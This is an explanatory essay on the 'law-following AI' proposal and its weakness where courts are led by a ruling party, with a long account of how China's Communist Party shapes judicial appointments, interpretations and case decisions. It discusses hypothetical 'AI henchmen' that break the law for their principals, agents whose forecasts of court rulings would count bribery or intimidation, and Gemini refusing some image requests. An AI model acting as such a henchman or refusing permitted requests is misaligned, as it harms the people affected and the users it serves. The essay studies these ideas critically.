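# Law-following AI in legal systems that subordinate courts to a ruling party

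## What is law-following AI, and why does it depend on courts?

Law-following AI is a proposal for building AI agents that work loyally for their users but refuse to break the law for them. AI agents are software systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. The lawyers who developed the idea had American institutions in mind, where an elected legislature makes the law and independent courts settle disputes over what it means. In China, and in some other states where one party holds power permanently, official doctrine places the courts under that party's leadership. A law-following agent there would normally rely on the courts to determine what the law is, so its understanding of the law would depend on institutions the party leads.

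### Loyalty with a legal limit

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the fullest statement of the proposal in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They write about agents more capable than any that existed at the time, which could do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as an expert could. Some would work for governments, where they might start legal proceedings, read tax records, decide who gets benefits or operate drones.

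The authors borrow their vocabulary from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The principal gives the instructions, and a loyal agent follows them for the principal's benefit. This definition doesn't settle what the agent does when the principal wants something illegal. A law-following AI refuses, while what the authors call an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves the principal. A competent henchman would still often obey the law, because the principal faces the fines and lawsuits. The authors compare the henchman to the "bad man" described in 1897 by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only for the material consequences it lets him predict.

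The difference matters most in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, discuss a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders the navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could be prosecuted if they obeyed. AI henchmen would have no prosecution to fear and no duty to refuse, since current law puts duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore propose, among other things, changing the law to impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights.

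The authors care most that AI agents obey the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They do not insist that agents obey every law, and they would let an agent take some legal risk. They are most confident in their case where agents exercise government power, which is also where courts matter most. A ruling party that leads the courts directs the officials who give the agent its orders and also leads the judges who decide which orders are lawful.

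### Why law and not the developer's values

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for making a system keep to some set of constraints, the most basic of which is the user's intent. An intent-aligned agent does what its user means it to do, even if the user has bad aims. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI alignment, who observed that Kim Jong-un could use perfect alignment techniques to train systems that help him surveil and crush dissidents. A value-aligned agent serves its user within ethical limits that the developer usually chooses, and a law-aligned agent does so within the limits of the law.

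Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to write a harsh but legal letter demanding rent from a sick tenant, and then to forge the tenant's signature on a new lease. An intent-aligned agent does both. A law-following agent writes the letter and refuses the forgery. A value-aligned agent refuses the forgery and may also refuse the letter, depending on its developer's views about how landlords should treat tenants.

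This power of developers troubles O'Keefe and colleagues. Their main example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and said that the tuning had gone wrong. Critics took this as proof that a company's staff were building their politics into a product. O'Keefe and colleagues do not think the episode discredits alignment, but they accept the underlying worry that AI developers are a narrow group, and that people of any politics have reason to object when that group chooses the values.

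They argue that law is a better limit. Its moral legitimacy is imperfect, but "in a republic it nevertheless has the greatest legitimacy of any single source". One reason they give is that the framers of the US Constitution split the legislature into bodies with different electorates, so that a new law would need broad agreement. They also cite two checks that protect basic rights. Courts can strike down unconstitutional laws, and an independent judiciary interprets the rest.

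They also give reasons that have little to do with politics. People agree far more about where to look for law than about where to look for ethics. Legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims, and legal arguments are easier to evaluate than moral ones. When people disagree about a law, established procedures produce a binding answer, and ethics has no equivalent.

Most of the practical advantages of law-following AI apply in China, which has a constitution, statutes and courts whose judgments end disputes. The political advantages do not, because they depend on how one kind of state makes and checks its law. Their absence is easy to overlook because an agent needs only the practical advantages to function. A law-following agent can be built for any country with statutes and courts, but the reason given for preferring legal constraints to a developer's may not hold there. As Cotra's example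 shows, law-alignment restrains a dictator only if some law forbids what he wants and some court would apply it to him.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan state this condition openly in their shorter version for general readers, which calls law a legitimate starting point "as produced by our democratic system of governance and interpreted by our courts". The word "our" ties the claim to their own legal system. In a footnote to the longer article, O'Keefe and colleagues quote a textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who holds that law is legitimate only if its interpreters are democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. His test differs from theirs, since an elected judge who bends to the voters might pass it without being independent. A judge who answers to a party that faces no competitive elections would seem to fail both tests.

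A larger group, including O'Keefe, has since taken the same position. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field of using law to guide AI systems. They trace the advantages of law mainly to its public legitimacy, and say that legal rules come from politically legitimate institutions "at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law". By the rule of law they mean that everyone in a society, rulers included, answers to laws that are public, equally applied and not arbitrary. Even for democracies, they qualify their claims by describing what lawmaking does "ideally" or "in principle".

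But Kolt and colleagues do not use legitimacy as a criterion for choosing which country's law an AI system should follow. Their options are the location of the system's operation, its servers, its developer, deployer or user, or the people it affects. They add that a contract may stipulate the jurisdiction. Any of these could select China. They do say that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they treat less extreme cases as an open question. Still, their selection criteria would not keep an agent from applying the law of a state that fails the condition on which they base law's authority.

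### Reading the law or predicting the court

Whichever law applies, the agent will face cases where the text does not make clear whether an action is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues list this among ten questions for further research and do not commit to an answer.

The agent could study the statutes and precedents itself and act on the interpretation it found best. The authors see several difficulties with this. The agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order, especially if thousands of copies of the agent shared the same eccentric reading. People also need some way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to interpret the law or merely producing a rationalisation. And on some questions the law may be indeterminate, with no right answer.

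They find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would decide. This prediction rule ties the agent to an existing human authority, and it fits a view Americans have widely held since *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), that it is the judiciary's job to say what the law is. But some scholars, known as departmentalists, deny that judges have the last word, and the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. Another of the ten questions is whether Congress could require the government's agents to refuse to follow such an interpretation.

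The idea of prediction also goes back to Holmes. In the essay that introduced the bad man, he described a legal duty as nothing but a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting something. This is a little awkward for the proposal, because both the henchman and the rule meant to restrain it come from the same essay. But the henchman predicts a penalty to weigh it against the gain, while the law-following agent predicts a ruling to obey it. Legal philosophers have heavily criticized Holmes's account of what law is, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not defend it. They say only that someone who is unsure of the law may be justified in relying on a prediction to decide how to act.

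Even with that limit, the rule has gaps. Many legal rules bind the executive branch but are unlikely ever to come before a court, so there is no ruling to predict. A harder problem is deciding what the forecast may take into account. An agent that only predicted how a case would end could factor in bribing or intimidating the judge or jurors, hiding evidence, lying under oath, or persuading the president to grant a pardon. The authors point out that none of these seems to bear on whether the conduct was legal, though all of them affect what happens to the defendant.

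O'Keefe and colleagues use a familiar American practice to show that one can predict a court's ruling while leaving out improper influences. When federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, they apply state law under the doctrine named after *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). If the state's own decisions do not settle the point, the federal judges make an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. In an example the paper takes from Stephen Sachs, a law professor at Harvard, a federal court could not properly base its guess on the fact that the state court's swing justice is easily bribed. A bribe can change a judgment, but it does not change state law, which is what the federal court is trying to determine. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that if an agent is to predict courts, its predictions should have similar limits. Under this filtered prediction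 rule, the agent would forecast the ruling but leave out improper influences.

A hypothetical example shows how far the two rules can diverge. On a court of five, two justices are certain to hold a transaction illegal and two are certain to hold it legal, so the fifth decides the case. On the merits, there is an 80 per cent chance that she would find it illegal. But there is also a 90 per cent chance that someone will pay her to find it legal, and she always rules as paid. The plain forecast of a ruling against the transaction is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent, while the filtered forecast is 80 per cent. An agent following the plain rule goes ahead with the transaction, and an agent following the filtered rule almost certainly refuses.

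The filter needs a test for which influences are improper, and the paper's examples suggest two. Bribery, intimidation, perjury and hiding evidence are all crimes, so the filter could remove whatever the legal system itself forbids. Pardons do not fit that test, because the Constitution gives the president the power to grant them. They belong on the list only because a pardon lifts the punishment without making the act lawful, which suggests a wider test that removes anything with no bearing on what the law is. In the United States the two tests mostly give the same results, so the choice between them matters little. Where a ruling party directs judges with the full approval of official doctrine, the first test does not filter out the party's influence, and the second requires a theory of what counts as law in that country.

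Scholars who have since discussed the proposal see prediction as necessary but insufficient. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it "one crucial task" for a law-following agent, and add that explaining legal conclusions also plays a crucial part in a legal system.

### Capture and design

If AI agents defer to courts, people have more reason to try to control the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem in a question about concentrations of power. They imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and they expect the pressure on judges to grow with the stakes. One possible safeguard they suggest is to send disputes over the law governing these agents first to a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country. A panel limits the effect of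 any one judge's quirks, and judges are harder to pressure when nobody knows in advance who they will be. But random selection only helps if the judges in the pool are not all subject to the same pressure, so it does little when a single organisation leads them all.

Such safeguards address court capture, in which a political actor controls the courts in breach of the legal system's own rules or stated design. A president who threatens judges protected by the constitution is attempting capture. Capture can do enormous damage, but it leaves a standard for judging the courts' rulings. The constitutional protections remain on paper, lawyers can point to rulings that only the threats explain, and an agent following the filtered rule can at least try to forecast what the same judges would decide if the threats stopped.

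Party-led courts are courts that the constitution or official doctrine places under the leadership of a ruling party. When party officials steer a judgment through the channels that doctrine gives them, they break no rules. Capture assumes that a court has a proper state to return to, and party-led courts may have none. If an agent leaves the party's influence out of its forecast, it predicts an imaginary court, quite possibly one that behaves like an American court, instead of the court the country set up. If it includes that influence, it accepts the party's wishes as law wherever the party chooses to express them through a judge.

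A legal system that puts a party in charge of its courts can still forbid some kinds of interference with them, so it may have a partial filter. A local official who fixes a lawsuit for his cousin is presumably breaking Chinese rules, just as he would be breaking American ones, and a filter could screen him out. How much more it could screen out depends on what protections Chinese doctrine promises judges, and against whom, when it rejects judicial independence.

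## Why does Chinese official doctrine reject judicial independence?

Chinese leaders promise judges protection from meddling officials, government departments and people with a private interest in a case. They promise no protection from the Chinese Communist Party as a whole, because in their view the courts' authority depends on the Party's leadership. They say courts should have "independent adjudication according to law", but they reject "judicial independence" by name as a Western institution that belongs with competing parties and separated powers. An AI agent that took its list of improper influences from Chinese doctrine would need to distinguish interference by individual officials or departments from leadership by the Party as a whole.

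### The doctrine and its texts

The preamble of China's constitution has long credited the Party with leading the nation. In March 2018 the National People's Congress, the national legislature, added Party leadership to Article 1. The new sentence calls it "the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics" (NPC Observer's English translation, *Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The next sentence prohibits any organisation or individual from disrupting the socialist system. Shen Chunyao, a senior legislative official, told reporters that the constitution had always been clear about Party leadership and that the amendment strengthened the principle, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*CPC leadership stressed in constitutional amendment*, 2018).

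Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, applied the principle to the legal system that August in a speech to a new Party committee on the rule of law. In *Strengthen the Party's Leadership in the Comprehensive Rule of Law*, he listed Party leadership first among ten principles and warned that China must never follow the West's "constitutionalism", separation of powers or independent judiciary. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the text in February 2019, as Xinhua announced in *Xi's article on Party's leadership over law-based governance to be published* (2019).

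Both the amendment and the speech followed established doctrine. In October 2014 the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on law-based governance with more than 180 measures. Xi explained it to the same meeting in *Uphold Socialist Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics* (published in English in 2025), and gave the Party four tasks: to lead legislation, ensure law enforcement, support the administration of justice and set an example in obeying the law.

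In Party doctrine, the Party "leads" the legislature but "supports" the courts. Feng Lixia, a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, explains the difference in *习近平法治思想的党法关系论* (2021), an article on how Xi's legal thought relates the Party to the law. She writes that supporting the courts mainly means backing them as they exercise their powers independently and impartially. The 2014 decision barred officials from making judges act against their legal duties. Under it, those who interfere in cases face discipline, and prosecution if the interference leads to a wrongful conviction or another serious consequence. The decision also called for a system to record and report such interference.

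### From the people's will to the Party's leadership

The official argument starts from popular sovereignty. Under Article 2 of the constitution, all power belongs to the people, who exercise state power through the people's congresses. Under Article 3, the congresses create the courts and oversee them. So a Chinese court has no separate source of authority for overruling the legislature, as an American court has when it strikes down a statute.

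In this doctrine, the Party leads the people and forms their will into policy. In the 2018 speech, Xi describes how the Party's proposals pass through legal procedures to become the will of the state, and then law. According to Feng, any legislation that involves a major change of system or policy must go to the Party's central leadership for decision, and the Central Committee proposes amendments to the constitution. On this account, the constitution and the law express what Xi in 2014 called "the common will of the CPC and the people".

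If law has that origin, a judge who applies it carries out the people's will as the Party has formed it. A court outside the Party's leadership would then be claiming a mandate that nobody had given it. Xi repeatedly states the premises, but this conclusion about courts is inferred from them. The reason he gives for rejecting judicial independence is usually more practical. In *Provide Sound Legal Guarantees for Socialist Modernization* (2023), the official English text of a November 2020 speech, he says that experience has shown that China's system suits its conditions, and that past attempts to copy Western rule of law failed. Feng quotes him as saying that China's legal system has to match its political system, which has no opposition party and no parties taking turns in office.

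Even if the Party speaks for the people, one can doubt that it needs to lead judges. If a statute already expresses the Party's will, a judge who obeys only the statute is already serving the Party and doesn't need to be led. Li Lin, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, comes close to this view in *习近平全面依法治国思想的理论逻辑与创新发展* (2016), a study of the logic of Xi's legal thought. He writes that once Party policy has become law, acting according to law is carrying out Party policy.

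But Li also calls Party policy an important guide for the people who enforce and apply the law. He quotes Xie Juezai, who led the Supreme People's Court in the early 1960s, as saying that a judge can't bend the facts to his own ideas, but that his decision rests on the Party's policy as well as the law. Party leadership therefore adds most where a statute leaves a choice open, and in those cases a law-following agent would stop relying on the statute's text and instead predict how the court would rule.

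The objection that is harder to answer is to the first premise, that the Party represents the people. Chinese voters have no competitive election in which they could tell the Party that it has misread them. Anyone who doubts the premise has no reason to accept that the Party's leadership gives judges their mandate.

### The Party and its officials

Xi has had to address whether the Party or the law is greater when the two conflict. He answered the question several times in 2015, and in the 2020 speech he recalled calling it "a political trap". Li explains that if officials say the Party is greater, critics accuse them of putting it above the law, and if they say the law is greater, critics ask what Party leadership is for.

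Xi denies that the Party and the law can conflict. He treats the Party as a single whole that leads the making of the law and acts within it, so on his view it makes no sense to ask whether the Party outranks the law. Peng Zhen, a Party leader who oversaw legal work in the 1980s, had expressed the same idea in terms of obedience. In a passage Li quotes, he says that to obey the law is to obey the Party's central leadership and the highest organ of state power, and so to obey the whole people.

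The doctrine treats individual officials differently from the Party as a whole. Feng quotes Xi's remark that each Party organisation and each leading official must obey the constitution and the law, and may not pose as the Party itself. In *Officials Must Set a Good Example in Observing the Law* (2021), an official English summary of a February 2015 speech, Xi says that no one may use Party leadership "as a pretext to override the law". The doctrine therefore dismisses as false the question of whether the Party or the law is greater, but accepts as real the question of whether an official's power or the law is greater. Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese-language news in English, carries a loose version of the latter point from Taiwan's Central News Agency, in which power is "the true issue" for officials and organisations at every level.

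Li writes that the choice between Party and law may be a false one in theory, but it is also a practical problem. As long as some officials put their power above the law, the public will blame the political system for what they do, and the question will persist. He cites Deng Xiaoping, who in 1941 criticised comrades for thinking Party leadership meant that the Party's power stood above everything, and called the results the greatest stupidity.

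Under this distinction, an AI agent's filter could screen out an official's attempt to fix a case for a relative. But the Party as a whole can act only through organisations and officials, and the law binds each of them. Someone has to decide whether a committee is speaking for the Party or its members are serving themselves.

Xi accepts that Party committees should decide certain matters, provided that they don't override the law or interfere in enforcement to cover up illegal acts. According to Shanghai Daily's *Xi's speech rejects contradiction between CPC leadership, law*, he said the Party's say in such matters comes from its political responsibilities and is not a licence to intervene out of personal interest. Feng says the Party controls direction, policy, principles and the appointment of officials, but does not take over the handling of particular cases. There may be no public record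 that a committee discussed a case, and its reasons for doing so are even harder for an outsider to check. The speeches provide little evidence of how committees and appointments affect judgments in practice, which depends on institutions.

### What Article 131 protects, and against whom

Under Article 131 of China's constitution, the people's courts exercise adjudicatory power independently in accordance with the law, "not subject to interference by any administrative organ, social group, or individual". This protects courts as institutions rather than individual judges, so a judge overruled by his own court president can't easily complain under the article.

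The list omits the people's congresses because Articles 3 and 133 make the courts answerable to them. It doesn't name the Party either, and the dispute is over whether one of the listed terms covers it.

The term "administrative organ" in Article 131 doesn't cover the Party, because the Party is not a government department. Although a party is an association of people, the preamble and Article 5 refer to "all political parties and social groups" as two kinds of thing, so the Party is not a "social group" either if the words have the same meaning throughout the constitution. The drafters could have covered the Party without naming it by barring interference from any "organization or individual", the broader phrase used in Articles 1 and 5.

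Those who think Article 131's ban on interference covers the Party have to argue from other provisions. Article 5 requires all political parties to abide by the constitution and other laws, so a Party body that forced a court to rule against a statute would be acting unconstitutionally whether or not Article 131 mentions it. Article 131 does bar interference by individuals, and its plain wording covers a Party secretary who telephones a judge on his own initiative. Xi's distinction between the Party and its officials supports that reading.

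Together these arguments support protecting a court from lawless orders and from officials acting on their own behalf. They don't rule out guidance from a Party body, through approved channels, towards one of several readings that the statute allows. The text alone better supports leaving the Party out of Article 131's ban on interference. The courts can't settle the matter, because the power to interpret the constitution belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. An agent therefore can't resolve it by predicting how a court would read the article. Feng notes that the Standing Committee's Party group reports to the Party's central leadership on major questions of legislation.

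### Zhou Qiang and his critics

The doctrine became the subject of a public dispute in January 2017. On 14 January, Zhou Qiang, president of the Supreme People's Court, told a meeting of senior judges to resist "constitutional democracy", "separation of powers" and "judicial independence" as mistaken Western ideas. Global Voices' *China's Top Judge Warns Against the 'Threat' of Judicial Independence* (2017) quotes the Chinese wording, which includes a call to fight words and deeds that deny the Party's leadership. Global News translated one of his phrases as "bare your sword".

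The speech shocked people partly because Zhou was known as a reformer. He had a reputation for weeding out poorly trained judges and pushing for better pay for those with legal training, according to a press report circulated on the MCLC mailing list as *Chief Justice rejects independent judiciary*. But he had said much the same in 2015, according to Business Standard. On the official view, his reforms and his speech are compatible, because better judges who are freer of local pressure can serve the Party's policies more reliably.

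Chinese lawyers and scholars publicly objected to Zhou Qiang's position. He Weifang, a law professor at Peking University, warned that the public would lose confidence in a legal system controlled by the Party and might rebel. Others shared a 2012 interview in which Jiang Ping, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued for judicial independence, as Metro reported in *China's top judge warns courts on judicial independence*. Seventy-six scholars, lawyers, writers and others signed an open letter calling on Zhou to resign, which the advocacy group Human Rights in China publicised in *A Chief Justice Like Zhou Qiang Must Leave* (2017). Business Standard quotes a letter in which lawyers dispute that judicial independence is "Western" and describe it as a principle recognised around the world.

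Abroad, Jerome Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese law, called the speech "the most enormous ideological setback for a professional judiciary" in the title of a blog post (listed in Human Rights in China, 2017). Cohen and the Chinese critics objected to the rejection of judicial independence as an ideal. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, had criticized the doctrine's logic in 2014, when the Central Committee published its decision. He told the news agency AFP that if the law is really to be supreme, "nobody should be above the law, including the party" (SMU, 2014).

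The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, almost immediately dismissed as a "false proposition" the worry that legal reform would be empty if the Party had higher authority than the law, the South China Morning Post reported. It quoted Wang Zhenmin, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University, who denied any contradiction between the rule of law and Party rule. Xi has argued more fully in his speeches that the Party leads the people in making the law and must act within it, and that any official who breaks it must face punishment.

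This answers the charge that the Party claims a right to break the law. Gao's objection still applies in another form, because a limit on the Party needs someone outside the Party to apply it. Article 5 requires the investigation of all unlawful acts, but the Party leads the bodies that would investigate and try a breach by its own leadership. Li has continued to defend the doctrine, and in a 2025 essay, *Deeply Understanding the Jurisprudential Connotations and Original Contributions of Xi Jinping Thought*, he credits Xi's thought with historic achievements in law-based governance. Any such achievements have come through the Party's supervision of its own officials, and the doctrine allows no outside judge of the Party itself.

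### Vietnam, Laos and Cuba

Vietnam, Laos and Cuba, like China, have constitutions that give one party the lead, and these clauses all derive from Soviet ones. The 1936 Soviet constitution made the Communist Party the leading core of all organisations of working people, and a separate article declared judges independent and subject only to the law. The 1977 constitution gave the Party a more prominent place, in Article 6, as the leading and guiding force of Soviet society, and kept the provision on judges. Under Vietnam's 2013 constitution, the Communist Party leads the state and society (Article 4), while judges and lay assessors try cases independently and obey only the law (Article 103). Cuba's 2019 constitution makes the Communist Party the highest leading political force and has judges owe obedience only to the law. The Lao constitution makes the ruling party the leading nucleus of the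 political system and also calls for independent judges who follow the law.

On paper, judges in these three countries have a stronger promise of independence than Chinese judges. China once used the Soviet formula, and its 1954 constitution made the courts independent and subject only to the law. The 1982 constitution, which is still in force, instead has the narrower list of outsiders barred from interfering. Vietnam's Article 103 also forbids interference by agencies, organisations and individuals, and "organisations" is broad enough to include a party. An agent that built its filter from constitutional wording would therefore screen out more party influence in Vietnam than in China, though a ruling party leads the state in both. The wording would be a poor guide to what judges in either country actually do, but the Chinese text is at least more candid about the Party's place.

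## How does party leadership reach a judge's decision?

Party committees in China influence who becomes a senior judge and which general rules judges apply, and in a small share of cases they influence the judgment itself. The committees could not supervise every case, because the courts took on about 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's draft work report of March 2026.

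In the areas the Chinese Communist Party controlled in the 1930s, Party committees approved every criminal decision before a court issued it. The practice continued after the Party took power in 1949, until a 1979 Party instruction known as Document No. 64 ended it. In *Political-Legal Order and the Curious Double Character of China's Courts* (2019), Ling Li describes the selective supervision that followed. Li argues that the Party can leave courts alone in routine disputes because it keeps the power to decide which disputes are routine and to intervene in any of them.

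### Appointment, promotion and discipline

Under China's Judges Law, each people's congress formally elects the president of its court, and the congress's standing committee appoints the other judges on the president's nomination. Party bodies settle the candidates for the leading posts beforehand. Part of their written authority comes from the *Regulation on Political-Legal Work* (2019), a Party document, not a statute. Under Article 12, political-legal committees help the Party committee and its personnel department build up the courts' leadership. Under Article 33, a court's Party leaders report on their work to the Party committee, and the results count in their evaluations.

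Party control reaches ordinary judges through the court president. *Black Hole of Responsibility* (2012), by Xin He, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, draws on a year of confidential minutes from a lower court in Shaanxi province, in western China, and interviews with five of its judges. Xin He calls the president the court's political boss, with control over other judges' careers and resources. Junior colleagues were eager to agree with the president. In the discussion *The Judicial System of China* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Mengliang Dai, a Macau scholar reviewing Xin He's later book, adds that the leaders of higher courts often also hold posts in local Party committees.

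A judge who wants promotion can guess what the president would like without being told. This pressure starts before any case is filed and leaves no record in the case file. An agent that tried to exclude improper influences from its forecast would have trouble knowing what to remove, because nobody interfered in the case.

### Who decides what the law means

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has the power to interpret both the constitution and statutes. It seldom issues formal interpretations of statutes, so the Supreme People's Court does most of the interpreting. The court's judicial interpretations are general rules, often many articles long, which it can issue without any case before it. Lower courts must apply them.

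The Standing Committee ranks above the court and can object to its interpretations. Under the Legislation Law, the court must keep its interpretations within a statute's purpose and original meaning and file them with the Standing Committee. Ling Li reports that the legislature has often criticised the court for making law under the name of interpretation. In 2012, at the legislature's urging, the court reviewed 1,600 interpretations, about half of all it had issued, and decided to revoke 715.

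The court also selects past judgments and publishes them as guiding cases. Judges should refer to them when deciding similar cases and may cite them in their reasoning, but not as the legal basis of a judgment.

Party leaders take part in shaping the Supreme People's Court's guidance before it reaches lower courts. Article 20 of the 2019 regulation requires the court's Party group, the Party members who lead the court, to ask the Central Political-Legal Committee for instructions on important judicial interpretations. Ling Li gives two earlier examples. In 1998, Party leaders launched a campaign against people who used false documents to buy foreign currency. The Standing Committee made the conduct a crime, and the court then issued an interpretation on how to apply the new law. In 2010 and 2011, after food-safety scandals, Party leaders sent the court written instructions, and the court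 told judges nationwide to punish offenders more severely.

Local Party bodies make such rules for their own areas. The political-legal committee of Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, used annual meetings to set evidence thresholds for prosecution, sentencing guidelines and the meaning of particular crimes. The Beijing committee issued a policy in 2003 that let courts waive punishment for minor offenders who had shown remorse, compensated the victim and been forgiven.

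These rules are the form of Party influence closest to ordinary lawmaking. A judicial interpretation is general and public, and any Chinese lawyer would advise a client to follow it. An agent that left out an interpretation because Party leaders had asked for it would misstate the law that courts apply. However, the public usually sees only the finished rule, not the instructions behind it.

### Political-legal committees

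The central Party leadership and every local Party committee from the county upwards have a political-legal committee. Liu Zhong, a law professor at Sun Yat-sen University, describes these committees in *政法委的构成与运作* (The Composition and Operation of Political-Legal Committees) as coordinating bodies whose members include the legal institutions themselves. Court leaders can therefore end up settling a common position with the police and prosecutors. Liu warns against confusing the committee with its permanent office, which prepares and carries out its business.

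The 2019 regulation, in force since 13 January of that year, sets out the committees' duties in one published text. Its starting principle is the Party's "absolute leadership" over political-legal work. In a first reading of the regulation, *Analysis Of the Chinese Communist Party's Political-Legal Work Directive* (2019), Ling Li took this as a complete break with judicial independence. Under Article 12, the committees coordinate major matters between institutions and unify their "thinking and action". Under Article 13, they guide and support courts within the courts' legal duties. The regulation does not give committees the power to dictate a verdict, but it does not expressly forbid them from doing so.

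The most detailed evidence on how individual cases are handled is in local rules, mostly from 2010 to 2012, that Ling Li collected. Under these rules, a committee can "coordinate" a case on its own initiative or at the request of a court or another institution. Eligible cases include those where the police, prosecutors and judges disagree about the facts or the law, those that could affect social stability or the economy, and new kinds of case that existing law and policy don't clearly resolve. A law-following agent would most need to predict a court's decision in these new kinds of case.

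The committee calls in the officials responsible for the case, hears their reports and tries to reach a consensus. It then sends each institution a memo with its opinion, which states an outcome but gives no legal reasoning. In Qianjiang, a city in Hubei province, the committee told the court to send every defendant in a handful of unlicensed tobacco cases to prison, without probation. Other instructions are vaguer, such as advice to handle a case with caution according to the law, and the recipient has to work out what the committee wants. Courts may not cite these instructions in their judgments.

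The second procedure, case inspection, begins with a complaint or with a request from a higher Party leader. The committee sets a deadline for the court to report on the evidence, the law and its preliminary decision. Officials who miss the deadline or don't carry out the committee's opinion can lose performance awards, be transferred or be dismissed.

Coordination became controversial in the 2000s, when several people convicted of murder in coordinated cases turned out to be innocent. In 2013 the Central Political-Legal Committee told local committees not to coordinate cases with unclear facts or weak evidence. It also told them not to give specific opinions on the substance of a case "in normal circumstances". Ling Li points out that committees can still give such opinions in other circumstances, which nobody has defined.

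Since then the Party has strengthened the general duty to lead. In July 2025 the Central Committee issued opinions on court work (text in China Youth Daily, 2025). Under these opinions, Party committees at every level are to hear regular reports from the courts and resolve major problems, while courts continue to adjudicate independently according to law. The Politburo, the Party's top policy body, later reviewed a regulation on Party leadership of law-based governance, according to a university Party committee's study pack (前沿交叉科学院党委, *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编*, 2025).

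### Party groups and adjudication committees

The Party group within the court decides general policy. Under Article 15 of the 2019 regulation, it also studies major cases that affect political security or social stability, and sets principles and measures for handling them lawfully. Under Article 30, its members must carry out a collective decision even if they disagree, but they may take their objection to a higher Party body.

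Either the judges who heard a case or the court's adjudication committee decides it. The committee is a panel of senior judges that can decide a case without hearing it. According to the website China Justice Observer, the trial judges refer a difficult case to the committee, which discusses it from legal, political and social angles and returns its conclusion. The judges then write that conclusion into their judgment. *Only in China Adjudication Committees Serve Judicial System*, by the American human-rights organisation Dui Hua, calls the committee a principal channel for Party influence because most of its members usually also hold leading posts in the court's Party organisation.

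In the Shaanxi court that Xin He studied, members of the adjudication committee held their seats because they were part of the court's Party leadership. Only four of the eleven still heard cases regularly. In 2009 the committee reviewed 430 cases, spending roughly twenty minutes on each. These included 363 of the court's 375 criminal cases, though few were difficult. The committee changed the proposed outcome in 148 of the 363, and in 135 of those it largely followed the court president.

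Little of this had to do with Party policy. Most of the changes to criminal penalties were small, and many just raised a fine. Xin He thinks the court needed the money, and that committee members could increase a penalty without anyone suspecting them of taking a bribe. In civil cases the committee mainly helped judges share blame. One husband threatened to kill his wife and child if the court granted her a divorce. Her first petition had been refused, and judges customarily grant a second, but the judge proposed refusing again and sent the case to the committee, which agreed.

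The minutes do show deference to local power. When the local government needed court approval for a forced demolition, the court president told his staff to prepare the decision but to "wait for further instructions from the district Party Committee" before delivering it. In a contract dispute, court leaders told the judge to try to favour a local company with influential backers. When the company was still dissatisfied, the committee replaced the panel of judges.

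Zhu Suli, a former dean of law at Peking University, has defended adjudication committees, arguing that a group resists outside pressure better than a single judge and that nine people are harder to bribe than one or two. Xin He found no case in which the committee he studied resisted such pressure. His evidence comes from one court in one year, and the minutes would not record a refusal made over the telephone. But most of the members followed the president, so an outsider needed to persuade only him.

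In *Embedded Courts* (2017), Ng and He draw on wider fieldwork and interviews to conclude that administrative, social and economic factors influence verdicts as well as political ones. Ling Li accepts that local courts face all these pressures but thinks so much detail has obscured the courts' political character.

### Asking the higher court

A lower court can ask the court above for instructions before it decides a case, sometimes because it is unsure how to rule. Xin He calls the practice prevalent and says judges use it to avoid having their decisions reversed. The Shaanxi committee he studied asked for instructions in seven of the 48 civil cases it reviewed and in six of the 14 enforcement cases.

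An appeal is supposed to give the losing side a fresh decision from different judges. It loses much of its purpose if those judges have already told the lower court how to rule. When a lower court asks a higher court for instructions, the Party also gains a second way to influence the case, since the higher court has its own president, Party group and political-legal committee. An agent trying to predict the outcome may therefore need to consider a court that has not yet formally received the case.

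### Rules against interference

In March 2015 the Party and the government issued joint rules on officials who interfere in cases, as the Central Committee's 2014 decision had required. Judges and other court staff must record every such approach, including those made through an official's relatives or in a letter from an organisation. The rules provide for the protection of staff who record honestly. Bodies that lead the courts may still inquire into a case and coordinate its lawful handling, but they may not decide the evidence, the facts or the judgment. Unlike the 2013 ban, this one has no exception for unusual circumstances.

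The rules rely on judges to report people who may control their careers, and on political-legal committees to receive the reports. Under the 2019 regulation, provincial committees and the Party groups of the central legal institutions must report interference by officials to the Central Political-Legal Committee. That committee has publicised selected cases of officials who faced discipline, but these cannot show how many approaches judges left unrecorded. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines highlighting independent, impartial judicial work* (2025) reported that the 2025 opinions called for strict observance of the recording system.

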